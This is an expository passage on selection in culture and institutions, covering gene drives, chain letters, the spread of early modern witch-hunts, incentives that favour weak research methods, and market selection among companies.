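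Engineers can also design a gene drive that disappears over time. *A male-drive female-sterile system for the self-limited control of the malaria mosquito* (Strampelli, Willis and colleagues, 2025) describes a construct in which a single copy sterilises females but leaves males fertile. Because only male carriers have offspring, the construct cannot become more common on its own, even if all those offspring inherit it. It dwindles unless people keep releasing more carriers, and repeated releases eliminated caged populations.

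A self-sustaining drive would have far more time to change in the wild than in any cage experiment. Presgraves and colleagues expect suppressors to evolve against any synthetic drive that spreads at a cost to its carriers. These suppressors might silence the drive itself, or only the part that does what its designers wanted. In the second case, the drive could keep spreading after it had stopped helping against malaria.

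## Witch persecutions and chain letters

Some texts and beliefs, like some genes, spread without benefiting their carriers. Chain letters are the simplest case, because much of their text is about copying them. *The Curse in the Mailbox* (Burkardt, 2014) reproduces one that asks the reader to send it and four copies on within 24 hours and promises bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain. *Chain Letter Evolution* (VanArsdale, 1998) describes older letters, supposedly of divine origin, that circulated in Europe for centuries. Shorter, more secular "luck" letters appeared in the United States after 1900, and billions of them circulated over the next hundred years.

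A reader who obeys Burkardt's letter sends five letters, so the number of letters grows if more than one reader in five obeys. Suppose 18% do. Each round then has 0.9 times as many letters as the last, and 1,000 letters shrink to about 120 after 20 rounds. If 22% obey, the factor is 1.1 and 1,000 letters become about 6,700. A small change in wording, even an accidental one, can therefore determine whether a letter dies out.

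### The family tree of a chain letter

Bennett, Li and Ma (2003), in *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories*, worked out how 33 versions of one letter, collected between 1980 and 1995, were related. Most were faded photocopies of typescripts. Apparently, people had photocopied each version until it was hard to read, and then someone had retyped it and made new mistakes.

Researchers used a file-compression program, which saves space by finding repeated passages, to measure how closely any two chain letters were related. Suppose two letters take up 1,000 units each when compressed separately and 1,500 when compressed together. The separate total of 2,000 is a third larger than 1,500, so the letters are 33% related. Unrelated letters score 0 and identical ones 100%. Other software turned the scores into a family tree, and letters that shared a feature were almost always on the same branch.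 In the older letters a General Welch "lost his life", and in later ones a Gene Welch "lost his wife". His fortune went from $775,000 to $7,755,000 and then to $7,755. One letter mixed features of two branches, probably because its writer had a letter from each.

Unfamiliar names changed most, while the passages a letter needed in order to be passed on did not change at all. Selection would produce this pattern, since a copy without the instruction to copy would have few descendants. But Bennett and colleagues pointed out that typists also notice mistakes more easily in passages that make sense. The tree shows which letters descended from which, but not whether a new title won more readers than the old one.

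VanArsdale's much larger collection is better evidence about competition between letters. He found that some letters had accumulated copying errors, offhand comments and deliberate improvements that helped them displace their rivals. One successful addition was a pair of stories, one about good luck and one about bad luck, so that almost anything that happened to a reader could seem to confirm the letter.

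### Memes and copying biases

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" for a unit of culture that spreads by copying, such as a tune or a belief. He suggested that a meme could evolve features that helped it spread, even if it harmed the people who held it. Many scholars have dismissed the idea as a new label for what historians and social scientists already knew.

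Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson took a different approach in the 1980s, adapting the mathematics of population genetics to culture. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) explains the biases in their models. People may copy whatever the majority does (conformist bias) or whatever high-status people do (prestige bias). They may also compare the ideas and adopt the one that seems most useful or fits best with what they already think (content bias). These biases make some existing ideas more common without altering them, so their effect belongs in the first sum of the Price equation. People may also change an idea in a similar direction before passing it on, which Boyd and Richerson called guided variation. Its effect belongs in the second sum and can occur even if everybody starts with the same idea.

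A bias toward trusting prestigious sources usually helps people, but it can also spread something harmful. When Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican friar, published the witch-hunting manual *Malleus Maleficarum* ("Hammer of Witches") in 1487, he included a papal bull and an endorsement from theologians in Cologne, evidently counting on their prestige.

### How witch persecutions reproduced themselves

Historians generally estimate that European courts tried 100,000 to 110,000 people for witchcraft between about 1400 and 1750 and executed about half of them (Leeson and Russ, 2017, *Witch Trials*). Another common estimate is 90,000 trials and 45,000 executions. *‘Viral’ Hunts?* (Hofhuis and Boudry, 2019) argues that selection shaped the beliefs and legal procedures behind these deaths.

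Europeans had long believed in harmful magic. In the fifteenth century, a more alarming set of beliefs developed in the western Alps. Witches supposedly made a pact with the Devil and flew at night to sabbats, secret gatherings where they worshipped him. Jurists regarded witchcraft as an exceptional crime, for which courts could set aside the usual limits on torture.

These beliefs and procedures reinforced one another. After a hailstorm or cattle deaths, villagers would accuse a neighbour with a reputation for magic. She confessed under torture. Her interrogators believed she must have seen other witches at the sabbat, so they made her name them. They also believed witches could fly, so the people she named might live far away. Courts arrested and tortured these people too, and got more names. Each confession seemed to confirm the conspiracy the judges had assumed from the start.

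If each suspect names 20 others, the hunt grows as long as more than one name in 20 leads to another suspect who confesses and names 20 more. If judges believe sabbats are small local gatherings and accept three names from each suspect, the hunt grows only if more than one name in three leads to another such confession.

Interrogators had usually settled for at most 20 names from a suspect before the persecutions in and around Trier, in western Germany, around 1590. One suspect there named 60 people. The authorities took a boy's stories about the witches' sabbat seriously, lowered their standards of proof, and burned hundreds of people at the stake. The victims included Dietrich Flade, the president of the university, who had supervised witch trials.

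Large hunts also influenced other towns. News sheets, sermons and a book by Peter Binsfeld, a bishop involved in the Trier trials, spread the idea that witches were more numerous than anyone had thought. Belief in large sabbats, the use of child witnesses and low standards of proof became more common, and similar hunts followed in Ellwangen, Bamberg and Würzburg. In the province of Holland, people who believed in the sabbat tended to picture a modest dance with a few witches. Trials there seldom led to more than a few executions and attracted less attention. Hofhuis and Boudry argue that the ideas that happened to cause large hunts got the most publicity and so spread furthest.

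Kramer wanted more witch trials, but his manual mentions the sabbat only in passing, and a long lull in trials followed its publication. Hofhuis and Boudry suggested that he did not realise how useful the sabbat would be for spreading trials. If they are right, the idea became central to witch trials without help from the man who perhaps had the strongest motive to promote it. But there may be other reasons he said so little about it. For example, he was preoccupied with women, and people at the time thought that men attended sabbats too.

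The comparison between Trier and Holland supports the argument, but the two places also differed in their laws and government. Hofhuis and Boudry did not count the versions of witch belief or measure how far each spread. They ruled out chance because the beliefs seemed too well adapted to spreading. That is a weak reason, because historians know most about the hunts that became famous.

### Churches competing for followers

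Earlier scholars proposed hidden motives for the hunts, such as diverting the anger of the poor, keeping women subordinate or taking victims' money. Hofhuis and Boudry rejected these as general explanations because the surviving documents reveal no such plan, women were often among the accusers, about a quarter of the victims were men, and persecutors rarely got the victims' property.

Leeson and Russ offered an explanation based on intent that is harder to dismiss, because it is compatible with sincere belief in witchcraft. After the Reformation divided western Christians into Catholics and Protestants, churches in contested areas had to compete for followers. Ordinary people already feared witches and wanted them punished. A church could advertise its power to protect people from the Devil by prosecuting witches. The Catholic Church had little need to do this in Spain and Italy, where it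 could suppress its rivals directly.

Leeson and Russ tested this with records of 43,240 people prosecuted for witchcraft in 21 countries between 1300 and 1850. No good figures exist for the shares of Catholics and Protestants in each territory, so they used 424 battles in Europe's wars of religion to measure competition. Each additional battle in a country in a given decade was associated with about 8% more people on trial. The figure fell to about 3% after they allowed for lasting differences between countries and changes that affected all countries in the same decade. Battles in the next two decades had no clear relationship with current trials, which is reassuring because later battles cannot have caused earlier trials. Cold weather, a popular rival explanation, had no statistically clear effect, and the results for income and the strength of governments were mixed.

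| Country | Battles | People on trial | People on trial per million inhabitants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 104 | 16,474 | 1,373 |
| England | 65 | 1,197 | 326 |
| France | 64 | 4,159 | 225 |
| Netherlands | 54 | 369 | 246 |
| Scotland | 32 | 3,563 | 5,090 |
| Italy | 15 | 604 | 50 |
| Switzerland | 4 | 9,796 | 9,796 |

Battles and trials match only loosely across countries. Switzerland had by far the most trials for its population but only four battles. The timing matches better, but not perfectly. Trials began to rise in the 1520s, soon after the Reformation started, and surged around 1555, when the Peace of Augsburg gave German princes the right to choose Lutheranism. But they peaked around 1590 and 1610, during a lull in the fighting that lasted from about 1585 to 1615. Leeson and Russ described this lull as a religious cold war. They may be right, but then battles are a poor measure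 of religious competition in the decades when trials were most common.

They also gave examples in which the aim seems clear. Hermann Samson, the head of the Lutheran clergy in Livonia, on the Baltic, campaigned against witches to stop people from returning to Catholicism. Johann von Schönenberg, the archbishop of Trier, supported witch-hunting especially in areas where he was trying to extend his authority. But the Trier hunt failed badly as an advertisement, because Protestants used it to discredit the city and it killed members of the Catholic elite. Competition may explain why rulers began or allowed trials there, but the loop in which tortured suspects named others better explains why the trials grew until they threatened the people in charge.

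### Printing and neighbouring towns

Sociologists studied 553 cities in central Europe by combining Leeson and Russ's trial records with the dates of printed editions of Kramer's manual. The odds that a city would hold its first trial were about 30% higher when printers had produced nearly three editions in the previous ten years than when they had produced one. Cities were also more likely to begin holding trials if there had been recent trials nearby, or if trade routes connected them to many other cities. Being close to a press that printed the manual made no detectable difference, perhaps because books travel easily. Only five of the nine cities where it was printed held any trials, so local demand for trials probably does not explain why printers chose it.

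The influence of neighbours fits the idea that towns copied one another, but it could also come from rival churches matching each other's efforts. In 1628, Protestants in Wertheim asked their count to prosecute more witches, citing Catholic Bamberg and Würzburg as examples. The data on battles are a problem for the church-rivalry explanation, because nearby battles made a first trial less likely, even though trials were more likely after decades with many battles overall. The records do not show which version of witch belief each city adopted, so they can't be used to test Hofhuis and Boudry's claim that the versions behind the largest hunts spread furthest.

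### Why the persecutions ended

Leeson and Russ argue that the churches lost their main reason to prosecute witches in 1648, when the Peace of Westphalia fixed the religion of each territory in the Holy Roman Empire. Trials fell sharply around 1650 but continued at a lower level until about 1700, perhaps because people had come to expect their church to protect them from witches. The scientific revolution may then have weakened belief in witches.

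Hofhuis and Boudry thought the largest hunts provoked so much resistance that they undermined later ones. Critics developed better arguments against the legal procedures, and large hunts rarely struck the same place twice. Within a few decades, people in Trier recorded their anguish at what had happened. Persecutions became milder from the 1630s, well before the peace, which supports this account. The sharp fall around 1650 supports Leeson and Russ, and both causes may have contributed.

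The abolition of torture can't have ended the hunts, since it came only in the later eighteenth century. Courts had used torture regularly since the thirteenth century, so Leeson and Russ doubted that it could explain the rise of the trials. That long history is consistent with the loop that Hofhuis and Boudry described, which required torture, belief in the sabbat and a willingness to convict on forced testimony.

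### Sperber's objection that people rebuild ideas

The anthropologist Dan Sperber argued in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000) that similar ideas may not be copies of one another, even when one helped to cause the next. Laughter spreads from person to person, for example, but the people who join in already know how to laugh. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives the example of a student taking lecture notes who corrects the lecturer's spelling mistake instead of copying it. If people rebuild an idea each time they receive it, selection may have no accurate copies to act on, and the idea may be stable only because different minds rebuild it in similar ways. Sperber called the forms they converge on cultural attractors. The tale of Cinderella may survive because people easily remember and recreate the pumpkin coach,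 even though nobody repeats the story word for word.

Acerbi and Mesoudi replied that copying and rebuilding are two ends of a range, and researchers have to find out how much of each occurs in each case. Parents choosing a baby's name mostly select from existing names, while storytellers rebuild much of the story. Claidière and colleagues accept that selection sometimes occurs, but treat it as a special case of attraction. The same disagreement has since arisen over Spiralism, a set of mystical ideas that some chatbot users pass on.

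Even chain letters involve some rebuilding. When "life" became "wife", somebody apparently repaired the sense by changing "before his death" to "before her death". But photocopiers and typists preserved enough of the text for Bennett and colleagues to reconstruct a family tree. Witch beliefs involved much more rebuilding. Tortured suspects had to invent details, and leading questions steered them towards the story the court expected. Stories about secret gatherings with cannibalism had also circulated about Jews and heretics before the witch-hunts, so Europeans seem to have found such stories easy to recreate. Attraction may therefore explain why confessions were so alike, but copying better explains why the full set of beliefs appeared first in the western Alps and spread outwards, and why trials followed printed manuals and nearby trials.

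### Whether believers' reasons are enough

The philosopher Mary Midgley used the witch-hunts as an argument against memes. She thought that memes explained nothing, and that understanding the hunts requires studying the motives and fears of the people involved. Many historians similarly hold that accusers and judges prosecuted people for witchcraft because they believed in witches.

Hofhuis and Boudry agreed that the belief was usually genuine. A judge's reasons explain why he tortured a suspect and asked her for names, but they do not explain why he believed in large sabbats when judges elsewhere did not. Explaining that requires a history of his beliefs, and selection may be part of it. The loop also works only through people's reasons, since it was kept going by frightened judges who took confessions seriously. If Midgley meant that any account of the hunts must include what people believed,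 she was right, but that does not make selection unnecessary.

The reply works less well for ideas that people adopt because they benefit from them. In those cases, people's reasons for adopting an idea explain most of its spread, and calling it a meme adds little. In *Parasites of the mind*, Boudry and Hofhuis (2018) therefore rejected the view that all culture consists of selfish memes, and applied the concept only to certain systems of false belief that work against their believers' interests.

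### Ideologies that entrench themselves

An ideology can become entrenched in the same way if acting on it produces apparent evidence for it. A government that believes in a vast conspiracy may force prisoners to name conspirators and then treat the length of the list as proof. Its leaders may be sincere, in which case secret motives do not explain why the belief is so hard to dislodge.

Harm to believers does not necessarily stop such an ideology, but it limits how the ideology can spread. Since large witch-hunts rarely returned to the same town, they could continue only by reaching new towns. An ideology that passes mainly from parents to children depends more on its followers' welfare, because families it destroys can't pass it on. The most harmful ideologies should therefore tend to be ones that spread quickly between unrelated people. The witch-hunts are only one case that fits this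 prediction.

People can also stop a persecution without first changing what everyone believes. Medieval Europeans widely believed in witches, yet Church authorities prosecuted hardly anyone for witchcraft, and in 1258 Pope Alexander IV issued a rule to prevent such prosecutions. Later hunts grew because courts tortured suspects for names and then pursued the people named. A court that refused to do this would have stopped a hunt from growing this way, even if its judges still believed in witches.

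## Weak research methods that spread through scientific careers

Scientists can spread an unreliable practice while honestly looking for the truth, just as most judges in the witch trials sincerely believed the confessions they obtained. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, argued that this happens through careers. Students learn methods from their supervisors, and laboratories imitate successful ones. If careless methods produce more papers, and papers bring jobs, careless laboratories will train more of the next generation, and their methods can become normal even if nobody cheats.

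The number of papers a researcher publishes is an easily measured proxy for their contribution to knowledge. Selecting researchers by this number favours whatever raises it, including methods that add papers without adding knowledge. Developers face the same problem when they train AI models on users' approval or on scores. Many universities count papers when they decide promotions. *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion* (Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues, 2025) examined 532 policies for promotion to full professor in 121 countries. It estimated that 92% use quantitative measures of research output and about 61% count publications, while only 28% mention the quality of publications apart from such metrics.

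### Statistical power and false positives

A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. A false positive is a result that appears to show an effect where there is none, and researchers conventionally accept a 5% chance of one. Suppose they test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. With 80% power, they get 80 true positives and 45 false ones, so their false discovery rate, the share of positive results that are wrong, is 36%.

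Large samples give high power but cost more. A study comparing two groups needs about 390 people in each to have 80% power to detect a small effect, meaning that the group averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much individuals vary). With 80 people in each group, power drops to about 24%, but the participants needed for 1,000 large studies are enough for 5,000 small ones. If a tenth of the hypotheses are still true, the small studies yield 120 true positives and 225 false ones. That is nearly three times as many positive results as the large studies yield, but 65% of them are wrong. Journals prefer positive results, so running the small studies is better for a researcher's career.

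### A model of competing laboratories

Smaldino and McElreath simulated 100 laboratories that differ in power (W), effort (e) and how often they repeat earlier studies. Power here covers the whole process of reaching a conclusion, so a laboratory can have high power with small samples if it readily finds support for its hypotheses. Effort runs from 1 to 100 and stands for all the work that prevents false positives. It takes time, so a laboratory starts a study in each time step with probability

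h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

Its false-positive rate is

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

If a fraction b of new hypotheses are true, a study of a new hypothesis gives a positive result with probability

bW + (1 − b)α

The simulations set b at 0.1. Laboratories can publish every positive result on a new hypothesis but no negative ones. The table applies these formulas to laboratories with 80% power that never repeat earlier studies.

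| Effort | Studies in 100 steps | False-positive rate | Papers in 100 steps | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62 | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76 | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

A laboratory lasts about 100 steps on average. In that time, a careless laboratory with effort 15 publishes about 20 papers, 14 of them wrong, while a careful one with effort 75 publishes about 8, 3 of them wrong. At the end of every step, the program draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then draws ten again, and the one with the most accumulated reward founds a new laboratory, which inherits its methods with an occasional small change. A careless laboratory will usually win this second draw against careful ones of similar age. If laboratories simply left successors in proportion to their papers, the careless type would grow from one in a hundred to half the population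 in about five generations.

When Smaldino and McElreath held effort constant and let power change, both power and the false-positive rate rose to 100%, so every study gave a positive result. They considered this unrealistic because institutions can check some aspects of power, so they fixed power at 80% and let effort change from a starting value of 75. Effort fell to a low level, and the false discovery rate rose. Each laboratory in the model keeps the effort it inherited rather than responding to incentives, and average effort falls because careful laboratories leave fewer successors.

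The simulations ran for a million steps, or about 10,000 laboratory lifetimes. They needed many generations because inherited changes were rare and small. A laboratory with an effort level of 74, for example, publishes only about 0.6% more than one with a level of 75. Real laboratories differ far more and also copy one another directly, which would speed up the change. The model therefore predicts the direction of change but not how many years it would take.

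### Replication studies in the model

Replication, the repeating of published studies, ought to expose careless laboratories. Smaldino and McElreath modelled conditions that strongly favoured it. Laboratories could publish every replication for half the reward of a new result, and a laboratory whose own result failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing it. Replications rose slowly from 1% to about 8% of studies, but the laboratories' effort still fell.

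The 8% figure came from a programming error that made the original model ignore each laboratory's own replication rate. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) describes rebuilding the model from its written description, before the original authors became involved. In the corrected model, replication rose to nearly 100% of studies after about 730,000 steps, because a replication was always publishable, however little effort went into it. Once effort had fallen far enough, new hypotheses gave positive results so often that they were rewarded more than replications, and replication declined again. The false-positive rate still ended at 67%. In their *Correction* (2023), Smaldino and McElreath acknowledged the error and said that their conclusions still stood.

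Even when simulated laboratories had to spend 25% or 50% of their studies on replication, the effort they put into careful research still fell to the minimum, though more slowly. A direct comparison of laboratories with effort levels of 75 and 15 showed why. With enough replication, careful laboratories did better on average, but a few careless ones were never caught, and these earned the highest rewards. The laboratory with the highest rewards in each group of ten founded the next one, so these few had the most influence on later laboratories. Punishing carelessness may therefore fail in a field where a few top researchers train most of the successful students, even if it leaves the average careless researcher worse off.

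### What the survey of statistical power found

In the same article, Smaldino and McElreath also surveyed real research, combining 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences that covered papers published between 1960 and 2011. The average power to detect a small effect was 24%, so studies would miss such an effect about three times in four. The year of publication accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation in power. The psychologist Jacob Cohen had published a much-cited warning about low power in 1962, but it apparently had no effect on the average.

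The reviews were not a random sample, since many came from a search of papers that cited one earlier survey. A bigger problem is that a flat trend is weak evidence of selection. The model predicts a decline from careful methods to careless ones, but power was already low when the survey began. Selection may have lowered it before then, or researchers may have kept using small samples because they were cheap and customary. The survey shows that a poor practice persisted, but not that laboratories with low power placed more students than others, as selection would require. Smaldino and McElreath themselves called the evidence persuasive but not conclusive.

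Published research is also much more reliable than in the model's end state, where only 12% of positive results are true. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018. About 55% succeeded by the usual standard of a statistically significant result in the original direction, although other measures gave rates from 29% to 75%. Fields may test hypotheses that are more likely to be true than the model assumes. Careers also depend on more than the number of papers, as Smaldino and McElreath acknowledged, and respect from colleagues may protect some careful laboratories.

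### Stewart and Plotkin on choosing better hypotheses

In the first model, effort has no effect on which hypotheses a laboratory tests. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, changed this assumption. A laboratory that reads widely and develops theory can pick hypotheses that are more likely to be true, so they made the chance of picking a true one

P(T) = (b₀ + b₁(e − 1)) / e

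Here b₀ is the chance at minimum effort, and b₁ is the limit it approaches as effort grows. With b₀ at 1% and b₁ at 25%, the chance is 13% at effort 2 and almost 23% at effort 10.

The simulations covered three cases. When every hypothesis had a 1% chance of being true, effort collapsed, as in the first model. It also collapsed when every hypothesis had a 25% chance, because a laboratory could cut its effort without ending up with worse hypotheses. But when laboratories had to work to raise the chance from 1% towards 25%, effort rose and false positives became rare. In that case, a laboratory that became slightly careless picked worse hypotheses but still tested them fairly strictly, so it got fewer positive results and published less.

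Careful science is stable in this model only if the field's methods and theories are good enough. With the values above and no replication, the lowest achievable false-positive rate must be no more than about 8%. Replication could shift the outcome toward careful science when theory was available, but it was not enough without theory. Careless science is always stable too, because a laboratory that calls every hypothesis true gains nothing from choosing better ones and publishes less if it becomes slightly more careful.

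The careful outcome is also less secure than it seems, because the mathematical analysis covers only small changes in method. Suppose the lowest possible false-positive rate is 4%, and effort reduces output as much as in the first model but does not reduce true positives. A laboratory then publishes about 0.21 papers per step at effort 7 and 0.19 at effort 2, but a full paper every step at effort 1. A laboratory that dropped straight to effort 1 would publish almost five times as much as its careful rivals, unless reviewers grew suspicious of its perfect record. The result also depends on using a single number for effort in both choosing and testing hypotheses. If laboratories could vary the two separately, those that tested less strictly would publish more for the same quality of hypothesis, and careless testing would spread again.

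### Whether reforms changed what is selected

Psychologists began reforming their methods around 2012, after many well-known findings failed to replicate. One reform is the registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect any data and commits to publishing the paper whatever they find. This changes the model's assumption about negative results. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer it.

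Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, which would explain some of the gap, but the gap is so large that less selective publication probably explains much of it.

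In Smaldino and McElreath's model, publishing negative results would weaken but not remove the pressure towards carelessness. If every study became a paper, a laboratory that cut its effort from 75 to 15 would publish 22% more, instead of about 155% more. The remaining gain comes from working faster. Reviewers of a registered report can also limit this gain by insisting on a larger sample before the study starts.

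These stricter formats are still unusual. *Prevalence of Transparent Research Practices in Psychology* (Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues, 2024) found that 7% of 200 psychology articles from 2022 had an accessible preregistration, a plan filed publicly in advance, up from about 2% for 2014–2017. Researchers also do not always follow their plans. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes an analysis in which only 15 of 92 published studies of brain activity with filed plans kept to them fully.

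Ordinary papers have nevertheless improved. Bogdan (2025), in *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?*, analysed 240,355 psychology articles from 2004 to 2024. Results that barely pass the usual significance threshold, which tend to replicate poorly, became less common in every branch of the field. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Bogdan added that the median sample in social psychology had risen from 80–100 people to about 250. Top journals, which used to publish weaker results than other journals, now publish stronger ones.

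That change probably came too quickly for careful laboratories to have replaced careless ones through their students. More likely, existing researchers changed their methods, which belongs in the second sum of the Price equation. Journals have also changed what they reward, but it is less clear that universities have. Bogdan found that researchers at the highest-ranked universities tend to publish the statistically weakest results. About two-thirds of the link between rank and weak results seems to reflect these researchers' preference for subtle topics that are expensive to study, so universities are not simply rewarding carelessness.

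### Whether researchers knowingly game the measure

Researchers may instead know that their methods are weak and use them to advance their careers. Some certainly cheat, and SPSP's *Bad Science Evolves* cites the social psychologist Diederik Stapel's fraud as an example. Researchers can also exploit the system without inventing data. *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility* cites a model by Higginson and Munafò in which laboratories that maximise career success run small studies with 10–40% power. The 24% in Smaldino and McElreath's survey falls in the middle of that range, so low power alone cannot show whether researchers are exploiting the system or acting in good faith.

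Smaldino and McElreath cited evidence that psychologists often misunderstand statistical power and other statistical ideas, and noted that the common misunderstandings tend to make positive results more likely. Misunderstandings that damage careers are much rarer. Selection among honest mistakes would produce this pattern, whereas someone deliberately exploiting small samples would have to understand how they affect results. But people are also slow to notice mistakes that benefit them, so self-serving reasoning could produce the same pattern without any selection between laboratories. Smaldino and McElreath thought the truth was probably a mixture of these explanations, but that there wasn't enough evidence to settle the question.

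The speed of the recent improvement shows that many researchers can change their methods when journals and colleagues expect it. Inability is therefore a poor explanation for the earlier decades of low statistical power. But the improvement does not show that researchers had been gaming the system, because the replication failures also taught many of them that small samples were a serious problem. Records that followed laboratories over time could distinguish selection from gaming. If selection was at work, laboratories that always used small samples should have placed more of their students in research jobs. If researchers were gaming the measure, individual researchers should have cut their sample sizes when their universities began to count papers.

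## Companies under market selection

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, laboratories with careless methods become common because they leave more successors. Companies also leave successors and imitators, and some go bankrupt or sell themselves to rivals. As Alchian argued, a market can therefore change which kinds of company are common even if no manager does anything differently. Sociologists later tested similar ideas on records of whole industries, including the firms that failed.

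### Organizational ecology and structural inertia

In the 1970s most scholars explained organisations by adaptation, meaning that managers notice changes around them and adjust. Hannan and Freeman's *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977) proposed selection as an alternative. According to a profile by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2002), Michael Hannan wondered why failure was so common if organisations could change easily. The article led to the field of organizational ecology, which studies how populations of organisations change through foundings and deaths. Its main claim, according to Singh and Lumsden's *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* (1990), is that organisations face strong pressure to stay as they are, so populations change mostly because some organisations close and different ones open.

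Hannan and Freeman explained this pressure in a second article in 1984, which *Ecologists and Institutionalists* (Haveman and David, 2008) summarised. Customers, investors and regulators favour organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. To be reliable, an organisation has to do much the same thing every day, and one built for that is hard to change. Inertia is therefore a by-product of the reliability that selection favours. The article listed eight obstacles to change. Four are internal, such as money already sunk in equipment and staff who would lose from a reorganisation. The other four are external, such as legal barriers to entering a new market and the risk of losing legitimacy.

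According to Haveman and David, change usually makes an organisation more likely to fail, though struggling organisations may benefit from it. Part of the harm comes from the upheaval itself, even if the new arrangement is better. *Research*, Hannan's summary of his career, describes a project that followed nearly 200 young technology companies in Silicon Valley. Those that changed the basic terms on which they employed people became more likely to fail. Hiring a chief executive from outside slowed the growth of a company's market value but did not affect its chance of failure. Surviving companies may therefore be slow to change because the more changeable ones have failed, rather than because their leaders are defending their positions.

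### Density dependence and American car makers

A company's chances also depend on how many others of its kind exist, an effect called density dependence. When a kind of organisation is rare, customers and lenders are unsure how to judge it. Each new one makes the rest seem more normal, so foundings rise and failures fall. Once the kind is familiar, another one adds little legitimacy but still competes for customers and staff, so foundings fall and failures rise. This needs no plan, since an entrepreneur who only wants to make money will help rivals at first and hurt them later. *The Ecology of Organizational Founding* (Hannan and Freeman, 1987) tested the idea on American labour unions, and researchers have since found similar patterns in many other populations.

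The American car industry is a good example because historians have recorded even its obscure failures. Dobrev, Kim and Carroll (2002), in *The Evolution of Organizational Niches*, traced 2,197 car makers operating between 1885 and 1981, with as many as 345 in business at once. By the eve of the Second World War, more than nine in ten of the firms operating at the start of the century had gone, and three firms dominated the market afterwards. Exit rates fitted density dependence, though the effect changed as the industry aged. Crowding at entry also did lasting harm. Dobrev and colleagues estimate that a firm that entered a market with 300 others was roughly 80% more likely to leave in any later year than a similar firm that entered an almost empty one.

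Other processes can produce the same rise and fall in the number of firms. *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* explains the pattern among American tyre makers without reference to legitimacy. Innovation drew firms in, and those that failed to adopt the next technology had to leave. The data suggested that the Banbury mixer, invented in 1916, caused a wave of exits in the 1920s. This is also selection, but for skill with a new technology. The number of firms is also an indirect measure of legitimacy. Haveman and David described how makers of disk arrays, a kind of data storage, grew in number without becoming a recognised industry, because most came from other fields and kept their old identities.

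The car data also show that a trait that helps firms survive can later harm them. While the market was divided among many firms, those with a wide range of engines were less likely to leave the market. After a few giants took over the middle of the market, a wide range became a handicap for other firms. Wayne Works, Martin Wasp and Napoleon Motors did well in the 1920s, but then expanded their ranges, came into direct competition with the giants, and did not survive it.

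### How long listed companies last

Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues examined more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009 in *The mortality of companies* (2015). They treated a company as born in the first year it reported sales in a financial database, which may be long after its founding, and as dead in the year it stopped reporting them. A company that merged into another therefore counts as dead. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of deaths, while bankruptcy and liquidation together accounted for only 8%.

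Daepp and colleagues found that a company's hazard rate, its chance of disappearing in a given year if it has lasted until then, was roughly constant. A company that had been listed for 30 years was about as likely to disappear in the next year as one listed for ten. Half of a group of companies disappeared in about a decade. Estimates of this half-life ranged from 7 to 12 years, and the lowest is probably too low because it leaves out companies that still existed when the data ended. With a half-life of ten years, about 6.7% of the remaining companies disappear each year. Of 1,000 companies, 500 remain after ten years, 250 after 20 and about 31 after 50.

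Age alone did not make these companies safer, but those that were larger when they first reported sales tended to last longer. The constant death rate is only approximate. Fewer companies died in their first few years than it implies, perhaps because they still had the money raised by listing. More companies may also last for a very long time than it implies. Daepp and colleagues calculated that at a hazard of 0.1 a year, about 4,500 of 100 million companies would reach the age of 100 and none would reach 200. Yet several companies in Japan and Europe are more than 200 years old, and the Japanese builder Kongo Gumi lasted from 578 to 2006.

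A constant hazard counts slightly against the idea that markets steadily remove weak firms. Suppose half of a group of new firms have a 15% chance of disappearing each year and the other half have a 5% chance. After ten years the weaker firms make up only a quarter of the survivors, and the average chance has fallen from 10% to about 7.5%, although no firm has become any safer. Lasting differences between firms should therefore make the hazard fall with age. If it stays level, either those differences are small or ageing raises the risk enough to offset their effect.

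There is some evidence for the second possibility. Older credit unions in New York failed less often than younger ones, but only because they were larger. Among credit unions of similar size, the older ones failed more often. Old firms may have outdated strategies or too many rules. Ruef (2002) added in *Unpacking the Liability of Aging* that apparent effects of age can come from unmeasured differences, such as how much money the founders had. The effects of growth and ageing could roughly cancel out in the data on listed companies too.

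### Winter's conditions for profit maximisation

The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists may treat firms as if they maximised profit, because firms that behave otherwise will not last. Sidney Winter, another economist, examined this argument from 1964 onwards, partly with Richard Nelson in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). He found that selection leads to profit maximisation only under strict conditions.

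First, some firm must already be following the most profitable rule. Second, firms must stick to their rules, as Hodgson and Knudsen also insisted. The inertia that Hannan and Freeman described therefore helps selection, even though it stops individual firms from improving.

Market selection favours more profitable firms only if they also grow faster. Suppose one firm earns 12% a year on its capital and pays half of that to its owners, while a rival of the same size earns 10% and reinvests all of it. The first grows by 6% a year and the second by 10%. After 20 years the less profitable firm has about 68% of their combined capital, so selection has favoured reinvestment over profitability.

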